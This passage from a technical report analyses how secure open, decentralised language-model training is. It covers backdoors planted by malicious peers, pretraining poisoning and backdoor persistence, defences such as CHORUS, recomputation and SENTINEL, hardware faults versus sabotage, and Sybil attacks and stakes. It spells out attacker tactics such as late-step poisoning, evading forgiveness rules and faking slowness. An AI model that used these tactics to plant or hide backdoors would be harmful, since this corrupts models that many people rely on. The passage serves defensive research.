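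The second test looks for a sentence that the adapter has memorised. The peers collect refusals that the adapter tends to produce. For each such sentence *y*, they measure how much more likely the adapter is to write it after seeing it in an example:

Δ(*y*) = log-probability of *y* with the example − log-probability of *y* without it

Both values are averages per token. A clean adapter initially assigns the sentence a low probability, so the example raises it a lot, but an adapter that has memorised the sentence already assigns it a high probability, so the example changes it little. Each peer divides the sender's Δ by the Δ of its own adapter and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the example raised the log-probability by 1.07 for the receiver and lowered it by 0.08 for the attacker, a ratio of about −0.07. In the runs with one to three attackers, every attacker's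 ratio was at most 0.024 and every honest peer's was at least 0.110.

CHORUS reduced the attack's success rate among the neighbours to at most 2.2 percent, close to the rate at which clean models refuse harmless requests. Each test alone missed 8 to 10 percent of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. They rejected at most 4.7 percent of honest adapters.

A defence that compares the adapters' numbers did much worse. Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns, an existing detector that looks for updates with unusual signs or directions. It rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and, in the worst case, missed a quarter of the attacker's.

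Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker that knew which words the first test would use and trained its adapter to pass. By round 15, the adapter would have passed the first test, but the second test still caught it. They didn't report trying an attacker that trained against the second test, the natural next step.

The main limitation of CHORUS is that it only checks for backdoors that cause refusals, which it recognises by a list of 18 phrases. It isn't designed to detect backdoors that make a model answer requests it should refuse, such as those planted by Tang and colleagues and by Ersoy and colleagues. It also needs a model that can follow examples, so it would be of little use early in pretraining. It made training take three to four times as long, and it assumes that most of each peer's neighbours are honest.

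### What the five defences would catch

Vetting reduces the number of people who can try to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't help much once an attacker is inside. A single participant was enough to plant one in all four experiments above, and a compromised server in a vetted run could do the same.

Recomputation is the strongest of the five defences against backdoors. It compares an update with the correct result, whereas the other defences test whether the update looks normal or useful. If the data and random seed are fixed, a malicious update differs from the correct one however harmless it looks, and any honest validator that recomputes it will find the difference.

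The attacker's best hope is to finish before a check catches it. In BTARD's main tests, each false update had a 3.75 percent chance of being caught, so an attacker that needs *k* false updates gets them all through with probability (1 − 0.0375)^*k*. This is 68 percent for 10 updates and 2 percent for 100, however slowly the attacker sends them. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how many updates a backdoor needs when clipping and averaging weaken each one, which is unknown.

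Banning the attacker leaves its earlier updates in the model. After a sabotage attempt, the organisers can watch the loss recover, but they have no similar sign that a backdoor has gone. Going back to a copy of the model from before the attacker joined would be safer.

Recomputation doesn't protect against poisoned text in the public dataset, because every honest peer would compute the malicious update and every check would confirm it. Recomputation also isn't available when participants' data are private, as in the experiments on federated fine-tuning, or when peers can choose their own data, as in Gauntlet.

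Clipping doesn't stop a patient attacker from accumulating many small changes to the model, which is how Huang, Shao and Baluta's watermark got past a robust averaging rule. It is still useful alongside recomputation, because the attacker has to send more false updates, any of which might be checked.

Gauntlet's loss score has the same weakness that Tang and colleagues exploited in the task check. Its test for copied work doesn't stop the attacker either, because the attacker can train honestly on its assigned text while also planting hidden behaviour.

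SENTINEL's running averages might detect a sudden change to a stage, but they have to follow gradual ones because honest stages also change during training. The verifiers also stop counting a violation after 100 clean steps, so that a brief fault doesn't get an honest peer banned. Both features could help an attacker who makes small changes. Nobody appears to have run Ersoy and colleagues' attack against SENTINEL. Doing so would take few resources and would test both sides' claims.

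### Would an early backdoor survive a long run?

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the attacker starts with a capable model and training is short. In pretraining, a backdoor planted in the first week would have to persist through months of updates from honest peers.

Some backdoors fade quickly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning cut a simple backdoor's success rate to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and to below 5 percent in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Other kinds last longer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites a study in which poisoning persisted through later training, along with several that explored clean fine-tuning as a remedy.

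The best evidence on pretraining comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, training on human-style preferences and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if any of 32 attempts worked, on the grounds that a real attacker would also get many tries. One of the two types of poisoned text was much less effective.

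That experiment used poisoned data rather than a malicious peer, but 0.1 percent is small compared with the share one peer controls in an open run. In Covenant-72B, each contributor supplied about 6 percent of the updates in a typical round. A peer could presumably train on poisoned text, although it could influence training only until it left. The study therefore makes a pretraining backdoor seem plausible, but we can't tell from it how long the backdoor would last after the attacker left.

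Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, propose using this fading as a defence. In their system, a different trainer computes each step, and an attacker can act only when the organiser picks it. If a share *q* of the steps is honest, a share *p* is malicious, and the backdoor can survive *π* honest steps in a row, the expected time until it fades is

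(1 − *q*^(*π*+1)) / (*p* · *q*^(*π*+1))

In the experiment, the backdoor took about two malicious steps to plant and survived 27 honest ones. With these values, the formula gives the results below. The last column also allows for the attacker planting the backdoor again. It shows a range because an honest step may or may not undo a half-finished attack.

| Malicious share of steps | Expected steps until the backdoor fades | Share of the time it is active |
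|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 0.3–25% |
| 10% | 181 | 64–95% |
| 50% | Over 500 million | Almost 100% |

Fading is therefore a weak defence by itself if even a tenth of the steps are malicious. Seddik and colleagues add random audits and make an attacker that gets caught less likely to be picked again. They tested this on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with half of the 100 trainers malicious. Without audits, the backdoor worked 99.5 percent of the time. Auditing 10 percent of the steps reduced this to 7.2 percent and added less than 3 percent to the running time. The audits were simulated, with an assumed detection rate of 90 percent.

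The result also depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait and poison only the last steps, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade. In Seddik and colleagues' setup, the organiser keeps the schedule secret, but that is hard to do in an open run with public code and a published data target. A simple remedy would be to do the last part of the training on trusted machines, though nobody knows how long that part would need to be for a large language model.

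Most large open runs also average many peers' updates at every step. This weakens each malicious update, but it lets an attacker who stays in the run contribute to every step, so there may be no purely honest steps in which the backdoor can fade. The numbers in the table therefore don't directly apply to such a run.

### Checking the finished model

An organiser can also look for backdoors after training, but ordinary benchmarks are almost useless for this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's output on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it on at most 0.06 percent of other prompts without the trigger.

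More specialised methods have had mixed results. Biswas and colleagues tested a method that looks for fragments of the trigger in text the model writes unprompted. They trained an adapter whose backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in the 586,120 characters it generated. Another method classifies adapters by patterns in their weights. It detected an attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters, but missed the attacker in all 22 cases where it averaged them in as other peers did.

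The first CHORUS test may also become less reliable with time. Early in training, the attacker's adapter copied the refusal in 93 percent of prompts, but by the last round this fell to 47 percent, probably because the adapter had memorised its own trigger more firmly. The second test got stronger over time, but it compares the suspect adapter with one the receiver trusts. An open pretraining run produces only one finished model, so there is no clean version to compare it with. Earlier copies from the same run might work if the organiser knows they date from before the attack.

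Further safety training is worthwhile, since it erased the sudden version of Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor. But the gradual version still worked more than half the time afterwards, so an organiser can't assume that a model is free of backdoors after this training.

### A staged attack would settle more than another proof

The most informative experiment would be a deliberate backdoor attempt in a large open pretraining run. The organisers could appoint a few peers to plant a harmless backdoor, such as a nonsense phrase that makes the model reply with a fixed sentence about the weather. They would tell the volunteers about the test beforehand, but would not tell the people running the defences which peers were involved or when they would act. They would publish the trigger with the model.

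Each attacker should use a different trigger, and some should stop early while others continue to the end, to show how quickly a backdoor fades. The organisers would test the triggers throughout the run and again after fine-tuning. They would also need to record how often each defence flagged attackers and how often it flagged honest peers. A smaller trial could come first, perhaps with SparseLoCo's 512-million-parameter model and eight workers, although one attacker among eight has more influence than one among twenty.

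If the backdoors survived while the loss and the peers' scores stayed normal, organisers would have a strong reason to require fixed data and recompute part of the work, even if that meant losing some of the freedom Gauntlet allows. If all the backdoors failed, the result would be reassuring but less conclusive, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

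## Can a faulty machine be told from a malicious one?

Recomputation is a strong defence against backdoors because it treats any difference from the correct result as an offence. But honest machines also return different results, because their graphics cards round numbers differently, their chips produce errors and their connections fail. Other peers see only the numbers a machine sends and when they arrive, and an attacker can imitate almost every honest fault.

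A training run can discard a bad result whether the peer that sent it is faulty or malicious. The difference matters mainly in deciding whether to keep the peer.

### Rounding, defective chips and slow machines

Rounding is the most harmless cause of a mismatch. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Training often uses BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each addition rounds down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Graphics cards add up thousands of products at once, and different cards and software versions split these sums differently. Cards usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the differences much smaller than in this example but doesn't remove them.

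A defective chip can also return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Data-center cards have error-correcting codes for their memory, but the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that these codes don't cover the arithmetic circuits. Laguna's developers traced errors to a machine that had already taken part in earlier training runs, where it caused only subtle symptoms because the activations were smaller.

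The size of such an error depends on which bit flips. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate that changing a single exponent bit of a BF16 number from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by between 2 and 2¹²⁸. The largest of these factors turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the same training on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines with real defects that had failed a cloud provider's tests. On the worst machine, 2.9 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. On others, errors were extremely rare. The error in a full gradient never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's length. In pretraining, the loss curves looked the same as on the healthy machine, although the weights slowly drifted away from the healthy machine's. But in fine-tuning, the loss on one machine jumped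 near the end of a run, and the resulting model scored zero on its test.

A defective chip's errors can therefore look like harmless rounding or like sabotage. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective cards from production training and found that hardware faults were often indistinguishable from software problems.

Some machines compute correctly but too slowly. According to *GUARD*, a system for finding such machines in large clusters, standard health checks mainly test whether the hardware works, so they often miss slow machines. Home peers have further reasons to be late, such as a busy connection or a laptop that goes to sleep.

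### How common honest faults are

The best figures on hardware faults come from data centers. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) notes that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours with 16,000 graphics cards. Silent corruption is much rarer, or at least noticed less often. Ma and colleagues cite Meta, which attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

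Open runs are much smaller. Covenant-72B had about 17 contributing peers at a time, each with at least eight cards, for a total of roughly 135. At Meta's rates, a group of that size would have a hardware failure every two weeks and an interruption from silent corruption about every three years.

Volunteers' machines are probably worse than this. Data centers test their cards and remove bad ones, though Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed over 60 percent of the defective cards. Cards also wear out. Some of Ma and colleagues' machines were healthy at first and began to fail after use in training. Honest machines with the same defect can also look like colluding attackers. In a 2019 discussion cited by Gorbunov and colleagues, volunteers for SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, discussed faulty AMD cards that were confirming each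 other's wrong results.

Departures are far more common than any of these faults. In Pluralis-8B, about 15 peers left on an average day. A rule that treats absence as an offence will therefore mostly punish honest people.

### When one bit is enough for a ban

BTARD's validators compare hashes, which can't distinguish a rounding difference from an attack because changing a single bit of the data changes the hash completely. Suppose one gradient value in a million rounds differently on another GPU. ALBERT-large, the language model in BTARD's tests, has about 18 million values, so a gradient would contain about 18 differences on average. If the differences are independent, the chance that the two hashes match is about 1 in 66 million.

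In this case, BTARD would split the run as well as ban the wrong peer, because Gorbunov and colleagues let every peer decide on bans by itself. Suppose ten peers have one type of card and six have another, and a validator from the smaller group accuses a peer from the larger one. The six peers recompute the gradient, find a mismatch and ban the accused. The ten peers find no mismatch and ban the validator. The run has now split by card type, with no attacker involved. The published language-model tests would not have exposed this problem, since all the machines used the same type of card.

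The same kind of check is very useful inside one organisation. The developers of the Laguna models used hashes to find defective cards, and the checks also exposed software bugs that had made copies of the model diverge. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses bit-by-bit comparison to debug production training. If a hash doesn't match, the engineers can remove the machine and test it. Volunteers can't inspect each other's machines, so BTARD has to act on the mismatch alone.

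### Make every machine round the same way

One remedy is to make honest machines produce identical results. Ma and colleagues did this on their cloud machines with a compiler that fixes the order of operations, and all 15 healthy machines in their comparison group produced exactly the same results. This shows that much of the variation between machines of the same type comes from software, and that exact checks are practical if everyone uses the same hardware and program.

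It is harder to get identical results from different types of cards, because the software would have to add numbers in the same order on all of them, even when another order would be faster on a particular card. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that most of the computation in training runs in closed libraries from the hardware makers, which outside software can't modify. A volunteer project would therefore have to replace those libraries, probably with slower code.

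Fixed-order arithmetic would slow every peer at every step, not just when a validator checked its work. For example, if it made all the machines 20 percent slower, it would use up more computing power than two validators among 16 peers, which take 12.5 percent.

Having peers check only others with the same graphics card and software would take less computing power. BOINC can match computers in a similar way when it sends out duplicate jobs. But a small group of matching machines might contain few honest validators, and an attacker could choose a rare card for that reason. Peers would also need to agree on which group's verdict counts when a validator makes an accusation.

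### Allow a margin of error

The other remedy, which Nous planned for Psyche, is to accept any result that is close enough. But honest results can vary more than one might expect. When Xia and colleagues repeated the training of a 135-million-parameter model without injecting any faults, the final losses differed by less than 0.0005, but losses at the same step midway through training differed by as much as 0.0093. A margin wide enough to allow such differences would also hide many small attacks.

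Checks that take less computation than full recomputation have similar trouble. A checksum on a matrix multiplication can reveal an error without repeating it, but *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* explains that rounding in BF16 output hides the signal. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable on their defective machines and concluded that recomputation may be the best option. A threshold detector in Xia and colleagues' work had a false-alarm rate of only 0.061 percent but missed about a third of the injected faults.

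An attacker can add the largest accepted error at every step. Suppose a run with 16 peers accepts errors of up to 5 percent of a gradient's length, about the worst that Ma and colleagues measured. If one attacker always adds an error of that size in the same direction, its errors add up to 10,000 × 0.05 / 16, or about 31 full gradients, after 10,000 steps. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a total of about 0.3.

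Validators could help distinguish attacks from faults by adding up the errors they find for each peer and checking whether they consistently point the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues' momentum method uses the same difference between consistent and random errors. With one validator among 16 peers, each peer is checked about 625 times in 10,000 steps. Over that many checks, errors that always point the same way would add up to 25 times as much as random ones. An attacker could hide by changing direction, but much of its effect on the model would then cancel out too. The organisers would first have to measure how random honest errors are, since a defective chip may repeat the same mistake. A backdoor might also need less consistency than this calculation assumes.

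### Ban, discount or forgive

The three systems below all have to deal with peers whose honesty is in doubt, but they differ greatly in how severe they are.

| System | After one failed check | After repeated failures | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD | Permanent ban | Already banned | None in the basic protocol |
| Gauntlet | Multiplies *μ*, one part of the peer's score, by 0.75 | Loss of rewards and of a place in the average | Good work raises *μ* again |
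| SENTINEL | One violation, or an immediate ban if the deviation is 100 times over the threshold | Ban at five violations | 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation |

BTARD's rule, under which peers ban any machine that fails to send its data, is the least suitable for home computers. If 10 percent of the remaining machines crashed each day, a run that started with 100 would have 48 left after a week, even with no attackers. PRIME, which INTELLECT-1 used, also removes unresponsive peers but lets them rejoin.

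BTARD also bans machines with rare defects, though it takes longer. If a card corrupts one gradient in a thousand and a validator checks each peer every 16 steps on average, BTARD bans it after about 16,000 steps. By then the card has sent roughly 16 bad gradients. If these were no worse than the ones from Ma and colleagues' machines, the ban would remove a useful peer to prevent very little harm.

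Lidin and colleagues point out that peers can break the rules deliberately, because of a fault, or through honest attempts to earn more. Gauntlet lowers a peer's score in the same way in all three cases. Lateness is easy to prove because the cloud storage records when each update arrived and everyone uses the blockchain's clock.

Gauntlet's penalty is mild for one mistake but harsh for a peer with an unreliable connection. Suppose a peer's *μ* would average 0.6 without missed deadlines, the validator scores it in one round out of five, and the score's memory setting *γ* is 0.9. If the peer misses the deadline in one round out of ten, its average *μ* falls to about 0.27. The peer probably loses its place to steadier machines, but it can regain it if its connection improves.

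### How soon SENTINEL bans an honest peer

The effect of SENTINEL's rule depends heavily on how often it flags honest work by mistake, a rate Dolatabadi and colleagues typically aim to keep below 1 percent. The table shows the average time until an honest peer reaches five violations, assuming that false flags are independent and that every 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation.

| Steps with a false flag | Average steps until an honest peer is banned |
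|---|---|
| 1% | 880 |
| 0.5% | 6,200 |
| 0.2% | 340,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 million |

The times differ so much because the number of violations can go up or down. At a false-flag rate of 1 percent, the chance of 100 clean steps in a row, which would remove a violation, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the next change is more likely to add a violation. At 0.1 percent, that chance is 90 percent, and five violations almost never accumulate. Adding and removing a violation are equally likely at about 0.7 percent, so with a target of "below 1 percent", a peer could be banned within the first thousand steps or almost never.

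The target also applies separately to each of SENTINEL's four distances. If each falsely flagged 1 percent of steps and the errors were independent, 3.9 percent of steps would have at least one false flag. An honest peer would then last only about 130 steps.

The experiments produced fewer false bans than that. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a mixture of attacks on three datasets, and their percentages correspond to bans of 3 to 8 of the 65 honest peers in the stages open to attackers. SENTINEL was active for 4,000 steps in these tests, which would imply a false-flag rate of about 0.3 percent under the table's assumptions, although attacks in earlier stages may have caused some of the bans. Losing 5 to 12 percent of honest peers in 4,000 steps is tolerable in a short test, but a run of several hundred thousand steps would need a much lower rate.

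Real faults also tend to come in bursts. On many of the machines Ma and colleagues studied, long error-free periods alternated with sudden spikes in errors. A home machine with five bad steps in an hour could be removed from the run even if it had worked perfectly for a month.

The instant ban is the harshest part for a machine with a one-off fault. If a flipped bit turns 0.5 into 10³⁸, even the average of a million values will be far more than 100 times any sensible threshold. Honest peers should check for such values before sending their results. The check takes almost no time, and a peer that finds one can repeat the calculation.

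### How an attacker can pass as a faulty machine

An attacker controls its own computer, so it can fake almost any symptom of a fault. It can send one bad result and then return the correct one when asked to repeat the work, just as a machine with a temporary fault would. It can also claim to have replaced a broken card. In a data center, the operators could test the card themselves, but in an open run the attacker would report the test result.

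A faulty machine can also make fewer errors when it is being checked, so this pattern doesn't prove malice. One of Ma and colleagues' defective machines made errors at every step in normal training, but only very rarely when the researchers compared its results after each part of the calculation, because the frequent comparisons reduced the load on the chip. A validator that recomputes the work on another machine doesn't reduce that load, so it is more likely to detect the normal error rate.

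SENTINEL's forgiveness rule would let a patient attacker commit one mild violation, work honestly for 100 steps and repeat this for the whole run. That allows about 300 violations in 30,000 steps. But SENTINEL replaces the affected gradients even when it doesn't ban the sender, which should remove most of the effect of a flagged attack. The rule is therefore more useful to a lazy peer that wants to skip 1 percent of its work than to an attacker that wants to change the model. Such an attacker does better with signals too subtle to flag.

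Pretending to be slow can do more damage. Suppose a step normally takes one minute and the other peers wait up to ten minutes for missing data, which is about the default limit in PyTorch, a common training library. A peer that always answers just before the limit makes the run ten times slower, even if all its numbers are correct. A shorter limit reduces the damage but excludes honest peers with slow connections. Gauntlet ignores late updates and continues without them, while SWARM gives slow machines less work. Both are good solutions because they limit the delay without requiring anyone to decide whether it was deliberate.

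### Where intent matters

A run can protect the model from a single bad result without knowing the sender's intent. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, showed this for hardware faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When their detector found a suspicious update, repeating the latest training step was enough to limit the harm. Discarding a malicious update before it enters the average protects the model equally well.

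Intent matters more when predicting what a peer will do next. An attacker may wait until it has earned a good record or coordinate with other peers, which a faulty machine won't do. A defence built only for accidents can therefore fail against an attacker. For example, Xia and colleagues run part of the calculation twice on the same machine and compare the results, on the assumption that a passing fault won't affect both in the same way. A malicious owner could falsely report that the results matched. Defences built for attackers also work against most faults, but they tend to punish honest peers too severely.

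A sensible compromise would be to discard the bad result at once and check the peer more often for a while, instead of banning it after the first offence. In a 16-peer run, checking one doubtful peer at every step would take one extra validator, or about 6 percent of the computing power. A defective card will probably keep failing, and the run can suspend the peer until its owner replaces the card. A malicious peer would have to work honestly during this period or get caught again. It could attack once the extra checks stop, so they should last longer after each offence. This would work only if the peer couldn't escape its record by rejoining under a new name.

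## What open membership still requires: identities, stakes and trusted parties

If registering for a run is free, a peer with a bad record can come back under a new name. One attacker can also register as many peers at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Any defence that assumes an honest majority fails once these false peers outnumber the honest ones. Against nine honest peers, the attacker needs ten names, and if the run combines updates with a median, those ten can set the result for every weight. The attacker doesn't need ten computers, because false updates take almost no work to produce.

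Recomputation is a little more robust, because an honest validator can still prove that a gradient is false even when attackers outnumber honest peers. But banning the sender achieves very little if they can easily rejoin under a new name.

### Why it is hard to count peers

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies how a computer on a network can tell whether two names belong to different machines. The computer can ask a trusted authority, test the machines itself, or rely on peers it has already accepted.

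A test has to be a task, such as solving a hard puzzle, that one machine couldn't do twice in the time allowed. Douceur proved that this approach has two limits. First, a machine with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest admissible machine can pass as *ρ* peers. If a run accepts home PCs, the owner of a server 100 times faster can pass as 100 peers. Second, everyone has to take the test at the same time, because otherwise one machine can pass it under any number of names, one after another.

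Letting members vouch for newcomers can make things worse. If a run accepts anyone with three vouchers, an attacker with three accepted names can admit as many more as it likes. If 90 honest peers test newcomers at different times, even a single weak machine can pass the tests of three peers under one name, then those of another three under a second name, and so on until it has 30 names. A run that tolerates malicious peers behind half of its names could then tolerate them behind only one machine in 60.

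Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. He also warned that people can overlook the authorities their systems depend on. For example, a system that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns those addresses. The sahajBERT run similarly relied on Hugging Face accounts.

An authority doesn't automatically solve the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate.

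### BTARD's trial period

Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers earn membership by doing computation. A newcomer to BTARD starts with an empty public record. At each step it computes a gradient like everyone else and adds a signed hash of it to the record, but the other peers leave the gradient out of the average. The newcomer also can't combine slices of other peers' gradients or act as a validator. Randomly drawn validators check some of its entries, and it becomes a full member once *T* entries have passed. A single missing or false entry gets a peer banned, even after it has become a member.

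This is close to the simultaneous test that Douceur called for, since every name has to deliver a new gradient at every step. Suppose an attacker has one graphics card and two names, and computes an honest gradient for the first name with probability *p* and for the second with probability 1 − *p*. The expected number of names that pass *T* checks is

*p*^*T* + (1 − *p*)^*T*

With *p* = 0.5 and *T* = 10, this is about 0.002, compared with 1 if the attacker does all the work for one name. On average, an attacker therefore gains most by running one name per card, and its influence depends on its computing power rather than on how many names it invents.

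The trial has to be long enough for the model to recover from an attack before a banned attacker can return. Gorbunov and colleagues estimate that a trial lasting 10 percent of the training time would be more than three times as long as the slowest recovery in their tests, in which almost half of the peers were malicious. If about 20 percent were malicious, 1 percent of the training time would be enough. In their image-classifier test, which ran for 25,000 steps, a peer on a 10 percent trial would do 2,500 steps of work that is never used to update the model.

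Gorbunov and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and their convergence proof doesn't cover it. They acknowledge several limits:

- Attackers must have less than half of the total computing power, by a small margin. A malicious validator can approve an accomplice without doing the check and use the time saved to support another name. If validation takes an eighth of the computing power, the limit falls to about 47 percent.
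- An attacker might get lucky and gain a temporary majority. The chance that *m* names sharing one card all pass is *m*^(−*Tm*), or about one in a million for two names and *T* = 10. But the attacker can keep trying, so *T* has to be large enough to make success very unlikely.
- A banned attacker can always return by completing another trial. Bans therefore no longer limit the total number of attacks, and the run has to keep clipping updates until the end.

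The number of peers on trial can't exceed half the number of full members, and everyone else waits in a queue. An attacker could also exploit this limit. In a run with 16 members, they could fill all eight trial places with identities that post random hashes. Each identity would probably last a few dozen steps before an honest validator checked it, and the attacker could have a replacement waiting. None of these identities would become members, but honest newcomers might wait a very long time.

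The trial is also hard on home volunteers. A laptop that misses one step loses its membership and has to start again, even though its owner did nothing wrong.

### Gauntlet's rewards for strong peers

Gauntlet lets anyone register with any hardware. It relies on its assigned texts and squared rewards to make extra names unprofitable.

Whether squaring the scores is enough depends on how much extra graphics cards raise a peer's score. One ten-card peer earns more than ten single-card peers only if its score is more than √10, or about 3.2, times as high as each of theirs, with scores measured from the lowest in the run. A peer that processes ten times as much data may not score that much higher.

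A saboteur cares more about influence than rewards, and can gain more influence by registering under several names. In Templar-1B, the 15 highest-scoring peers all had the same weight in the average, however good their updates were. A saboteur with enough hardware for eight competitive peers would do best to register all eight separately, which would give it more than half the weight in the average. Gauntlet makes this harder, since each name has to earn its place with useful work, but doesn't prevent it.

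### What a rich attacker can buy

Minimum hardware requirements reduce Douceur's *ρ*, the ratio of the attacker's resources to those of the weakest machine allowed. A Covenant-72B peer needed eight B200 cards to be competitive, so an attacker with a gaming PC couldn't pass as even one useful peer, though one with 80 B200s could still pass as ten. The requirement also excludes most of the volunteers an open run might otherwise attract.

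A company or government may be able to buy a majority quite cheaply. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reports that people could contribute to INTELLECT-1 only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, through its own platform. The rent was around $20 an hour, presumably for a server with eight cards. At that price, matching the run's peak of 14 servers would cost about $6,700 a day. If INTELLECT-1 had been open to anyone and had used a BTARD-style trial lasting a tenth of its 42 days, getting 14 malicious servers through the trial would have cost about $28,000. That would deter a prankster but not a well-funded attacker. Larger runs are more expensive to attack this way because the attacker has to match more honest computing power.

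A run can also require a stake, which is cryptocurrency that its owner may lose for misbehaving. Stakes work well against false names, because 1,000 tokens carry the same weight in one wallet as in ten. But this protection depends on honest people holding most of the tokens, and a rich attacker can buy tokens. The threat of losing the stake deters attackers only if they expect to be caught, so it is a weak defence against backdoors, which are hard to detect.

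None of these prices stops a rich attacker. Proof of personhood, which gives each human exactly one identity, would make it harder to buy identities in bulk, although an attacker could pay people to lend theirs. An organiser that vets participants can turn away someone who is able to pay, but then the run isn't open.

### Stake and rewards on Bittensor

On Bittensor, the blockchain behind Templar-1B, a validator's influence over peers' rewards depends on its stake. Validators score the peers, and a procedure called Yuma consensus combines the scores. For each peer, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and lowers any higher score to that level. Suppose validators with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the stake give a peer scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Only 40 percent of the stake supports a score of 0.5 or more, so all three scores count as 0.2. The largest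 validator can therefore hold down a peer's rewards regardless of the other two validators' scores.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets together held a majority of the stake.

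Lui and Sun also measured how strongly rewards correlated with stake and with performance. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners (the peers doing the work) | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Stake predicted rewards strongly, while performance predicted them only weakly, especially for miners. This is a serious problem for a network that is supposed to pay for useful work. But the performance measure was based on validators' judgements, so it may not reflect the quality of the work well. The strong link between stake and rewards for validators is partly by design, since the protocol pays them according to their stake.

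The figures cover all of Bittensor, not just Templar, and end the day before an upgrade that changed how the network values its subnets. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to affect the concentration of power, so their results may not describe the network on which Covenant-72B began training seven months later.

As a remedy, they suggest counting each wallet's stake only up to the level of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. However, a large holder could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets, which would bring back the Sybil problem that stakes were supposed to solve.

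### Who is still trusted

Anyone could join Templar-1B, but the run still relied on a few powerful parties. Lidin and colleagues explain that the validator with the most stake supplied the list of top peers, whose updates went into the model. It also gave new and restarting peers the download location for the current weights. Lidin and colleagues say future versions could decentralise both jobs.

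The peers exchanged updates through commercial cloud storage from providers such as Cloudflare, so they did not have to connect home and office networks directly. But this made the run depend on the provider, which could fail or close an account.

A decentralised component doesn't make a whole system open. Nous Research describes Psyche's blockchain coordination as resistant to censorship, but at launch the company still decided who could supply computing power.

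The table compares the systems as their developers described or tested them. "Reference weights" are the copy of the model that newcomers start from or that other peers must match.

| System | Who may join | Who checks the work | Who supplies the reference weights | Malicious share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Contributors on Prime Intellect's platform | Nobody checks the values | Peers already training | None |
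| Psyche at launch | Peers approved by Nous | Witnesses confirm delivery only | Each peer keeps its own copy | None demonstrated |
| BTARD with the trial period | Anyone who completes the trial | Randomly drawn members | Every member computes them | Just under half of the computing power, without proof |
| Gauntlet in Templar-1B | Anyone | Validators with staked tokens | The validator with the most stake | No stated limit |
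| SENTINEL | Volunteers, except in the first and last two stages | The organiser's verifier nodes | Peers in each stage, ideally including a trusted one | Under half of every stage; most tests used a quarter |
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone, but only to generate samples | Trusted validators | Prime Intellect | No fixed limit |

INTELLECT-2 has no fixed limit on how many malicious peers it can tolerate, because its validators judge each sample against the model, not against other peers' samples. An attacker with a thousand identities can submit more bad samples but can't outvote honest peers. A trusted checker that examined every contribution would make false identities much less useful. But INTELLECT-2's validators examine only a random subset, so extra identities still give an attacker more chances to get a bad sample accepted.

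BTARD is the only system in the table designed to work without a standing trusted party. But its published tests used machines the researchers controlled, so nobody knows how the trial period would work with strangers. Participants would also have to trust whoever wrote the software, chose the data and drew up the first list of members.

### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT is a small project that invites people to train a language model together on their own computers. The model card for its *Crowd-v1* describes a model with about 658 million parameters and random starting weights. The developer generated the weights from a published seed and provides checksums so that participants can verify that nobody has altered their download. Anyone can also regenerate the weights with the public code and compare them, so participants don't have to trust the download server.

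The seed and checksum protect only the starting weights. After the first training step, the correct weights depend on what the participants sent, and neither safeguard can show whether those updates were honest. The developer doesn't discuss hostile contributors in the card, or explain who may join and how the project checks their work. The software may include checks that the card doesn't describe, but without any, a project of this kind would be open to the simplest attacks, such as a single enormous update.

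### Is a trusted checker compatible with openness?

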